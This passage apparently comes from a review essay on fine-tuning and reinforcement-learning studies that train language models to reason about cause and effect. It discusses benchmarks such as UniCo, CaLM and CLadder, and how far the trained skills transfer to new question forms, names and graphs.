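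The researchers paid particular attention to what they call "causally naive" questions, which look causal but need only a simpler calculation. The contingency equals the causal effect for the faulty light switch but not for the rooster. A model trained mostly on questions like the switch one would do well by treating every correlation as an effect. Without any control, 57.9% of UniCo's intervention and counterfactual questions were causally naive, and the researchers reduced this to 37.9%.

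They then fine-tuned three models on worked solutions from larger ones. The table compares accuracy on UniCo's own test questions, the average score on seven outside benchmarks, and the F1 score on Corr2Cause, which is one of the seven:

| Model | UniCo, before and after | Seven benchmarks, before and after | Corr2Cause, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.2 → 51.2 | 58.4 → 68.1 | 32.3 → 47.7 |
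| Qwen3-8B | 25.1 → 53.0 | 59.6 → 68.7 | 33.0 → 42.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.4 → 38.2 | 56.8 → 62.0 | 22.4 → 35.4 |

The gain on Corr2Cause is the most interesting because UniCo's questions state the causal graph, whereas Corr2Cause requires the model to work out what the correlations imply about it. UniCo does teach part of this connection, since some of its questions ask which variables are independent in a given graph. The transfer is only partial, as the trained models still score far below the 66 that o3-mini reached in 2025 with a single prompt naming the algorithm.

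Transfer also depends on the variety of the training questions. Training Qwen3-4B on 5,000 questions in only one form (symbols, code or stories) raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 points on that form but only 7.6 points on the other two. A model that had fully learned the rule from symbols should have gained nearly as much on code and stories. With the same number of questions, training on all the forms and rungs together worked better than specialised training, even on the kind of question the specialised model was trained on.

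Accuracy was only 1.7 points lower when the training set kept the natural share of naive questions than when that share was controlled. The control may have been too weak to show a larger effect, since about 90% of the questions about direct and indirect effects were still naive.

Dai and colleagues also checked 50 CLadder questions by hand and found eight faulty. In one, 52% of cases are "zuph", and the probability of "uvzi" is 58% with zuph and 23% without it. The overall probability is 0.52 × 0.58 + 0.48 × 0.23, or about 41%, but the official answer is that uvzi is more likely than not. Fine-tuning on such a question rewards a model for the wrong calculation.

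Dai and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B scored 67.6% on CounterBench before any causal training. Clarke and colleagues had reported near-chance scores for every commercial model. Qwen3-4B is a small model and is unlikely to be better at counterfactuals than GPT-5.6 Sol, so its result adds to the doubts about those scores.

### Rewarding correct answers

The training method matters at least as much as the data. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (Chen, Chen and Lu, 2026) compared five methods on a 14-billion-parameter model. The training questions covered seven kinds of causal effect in random graphs of ten variables. Some variables had sensible names and relations, some had real names with random relations, and some had invented four-letter names.

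After brief preparatory fine-tuning, the model was trained on about 3,500 questions using five methods. One was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked solutions. Two others used fixed sets of good and bad solutions and helped little. The remaining two were forms of reinforcement learning that rewarded each attempt ending in the correct answer.

The main test was CaLM, an existing benchmark. The researchers also altered CaLM questions in five ways to see whether the model had learned more than their usual form. These are the percentages of correct answers, with the two forms of reinforcement learning averaged:

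| Test | After preparation only | Worked solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaLM | 51.0 | 70.2 | 92.8 |
| Reworded | 47.0 | 62.2 | 85.7 |
| Reworded, with the type of effect no longer named | 33.9 | 39.5 | 89.6 |
| Only questions that require adjusting for a confounder | 39.2 | 53.9 | 83.7 |
| Two irrelevant facts added | 50.1 | 66.3 | 90.5 |
| Two necessary facts removed | 51.9 | 54.4 | 82.4 |

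The model trained on worked solutions lost most of its advantage when the question no longer named the effect to calculate. It had apparently learned to match a formula to the effect's name. The models trained by reinforcement learning lost only about three points.

The confounder questions are the strongest evidence that these models learned a causal rule. Many ordinary questions, like the one about the light switch, can be answered by subtracting one given probability from another, but that gives the wrong answer on the confounder questions. To get 84% of them right, a model has to identify the confounder from the graph and adjust for it.

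The last row is harder to interpret. The prompt specified what to write if information was missing, and the researchers had made every question in the set unanswerable, so a model that always gave that reply would score 100%. Mixing in answerable questions would show whether the model gives that reply only when information is missing.

The best version's 93.5% on CaLM is also less impressive than it looks next to the 55.4% for OpenAI's o3, because Chen and colleagues built their training questions using CaLM's method. DeepSeek-R1, which like o3 was not trained on those questions, gained eight points when the benchmark's questions were reworded, so some of the benchmark's difficulty came from its phrasing.

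Dai and colleagues trained their three models on the same data, and the average on the seven outside benchmarks rose by only 0.5 to 3.7 points. However, they used worked solutions, so they didn't test the data with the method that had worked best.

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, found that reinforcement learning helps only if a model can already reason to some extent. They trained language models on questions from one rung of the ladder and tested them on others, always with new causal models. In models with at least 7 billion parameters, reinforcement learning transferred better between rungs than fine-tuning on answers alone. It reduced mistakes such as treating an intervention as an observation. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model attempted the calculation step by step but usually failed, and after training it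 guessed an answer directly.

Part of that advantage came from letting the model write out its reasoning, which the fine-tuned versions in the main comparison could not do. At 32 billion parameters, a model that reasoned in writing without fine-tuning beat a fine-tuned one that answered immediately. This fits the view that models partly know the rule but apply it unreliably, although thousands of training questions could also teach a model the rule rather than just remind it.

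### New names and new graphs

Models' trouble with invented and placeholder names now seems manageable. In *Vernier*, Yu (2026) took CLadder questions, such as one about a husband who sets an alarm clock, and replaced the names with labels like X₂ and X₃. Models often changed their answers, although the numbers and the correct answer stayed the same. Training on both versions of 1,500 questions closed the gap between the versions in several Qwen and Llama models, but worked less well for Phi-3 and Gemma.

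Yu then copied internal activity from a model reading one version into the same model reading the other, and this could make the model give the first version's answer. The model therefore still had the relevant information when the names were removed, and training changed how it used that information.

Yu acknowledges that this doesn't establish that the models learned a causal rule. CLadder's shortcuts work just as well when a variable is called X₂ as when it is called "husband", and a model that only compared the first two probabilities would show no gap. Better evidence is that the gains transferred reliably to CRASS, a separate set of multiple-choice causal questions. They transferred only weakly to another set, e-CARE.

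Several studies have shown transfer to new graphs. Dai and colleagues rejected any graph with the same structure as one they had already generated, so the models could not succeed by remembering particular graphs. But the numerical questions still included the graph, and finding the graph from observations is harder to teach. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) proves a limit on how well fine-tuning or examples in a prompt can teach a model to distinguish graphs that produce similar observational data. Its proposed solution leaves the language model unchanged, asks it which variables would change under an intervention, and has a separate program update the probability of each graph.

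### When a correlation in the prompt overrides an experiment

A model may also learn to use experiments and then ignore them when the prompt contains a misleading correlation. *Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026) studied this with small transformers (about 26 million parameters) trained from scratch on numerical records from simulated causal models. Given a few records in each prompt, the model had to predict what value Y would take if someone set X to a given value.

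In the 50 test systems, a hidden confounder made X and Y negatively correlated, although raising X actually raises Y. The greenhouse where the sickest beds got the most feed had the same structure. Xun trained a separate transformer for each kind of prompt and checked the direction of the effect it predicted:

| Records in the prompt | Right direction | No clear effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
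| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and experiments | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Experiments only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The experimental records were noisy, so even a perfect reader would get the direction wrong about 9% of the time. Four errors in 50 are therefore no more than noise alone would produce. The top row isn't a clear failure either, because the transformer could not answer "cannot tell".

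In the middle row, the prompt contained experiments on X, but the transformer still followed the correlation in 19 systems. Doubling the number of experiments didn't help. When Xun deleted the observations from the prompt, without retraining, the transformer got the direction right in seven of nine systems. In a further test with four experiments in each prompt, it was right in 31 of 37 systems with one observation added, 22 with two and 17 with four. Xun concludes that the capability is in the weights and that the context determines whether the transformer uses it.

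If that is right, a test that supplies only clean experimental data will overstate how well a model applies what it has learned. The habit of following the correlation is understandable. Most pairs of variables in the training data had no confounder, so the correlation usually gave the right direction.

The problem with this account is that every effect of X on Y in the main experiment was positive, so a transformer that had learned to always answer "positive" would have been right in all 50 systems. Xun converted CLadder's confounder problems into the same format and found signs of this behavior. In the 27 problems where the true effect was negative, the transformers trained with experiments got the direction wrong 24 or 25 times.

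Xun then retrained the models on both positive and negative effects. The model trained only on experiments learned to identify an effect's direction in systems like those in its training data, but it still tended to answer "positive" on the CLadder problems. The model trained on both experiments and observations now predicted almost no effect. It seems not to have learned to use experiments when observations were present, as opposed to having an ability that the prompt suppresses.

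Mixed records also misled transformers with 930 million parameters more often (14 of 44 systems) than experiments alone did (3 of 50). But with experiments alone, these larger transformers found the right direction in only 14 systems, so they had learned less than the small one.

These transformers read only numbers and are tiny compared with commercial models. GPT-6 Astra repaired more than half of the confounded-reversal systems in ACED, so leading models can disregard a misleading correlation at least some of the time. A more direct test would be to give a leading model the 4,800 half-hours of crowing and sunrise data together with a few coin-toss experiments, and check whether its answers follow the observations or the experiments.

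### Real data

None of these training studies asked a trained model to work out what caused what in a real data set. Dai and colleagues came closest, with a test on medical, legal and table-reading questions. They altered a step in the model's reasoning and checked whether the rest stayed consistent with the change. For Qwen3-4B, training on UniCo raised the share of consistent answers from 31.2% to 94.6% on the medical questions, with smaller gains on the others. But a model can reason consistently from a false assumption about causes, such as that nothing affects both who takes a drug and who recovers.

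Published studies like those in *CauSciBench* would be a harder test for the models trained by reinforcement learning, because the models' training questions listed every relevant cause. A model analysing a survey of schooling and pay has to identify family background as a relevant cause without being told.
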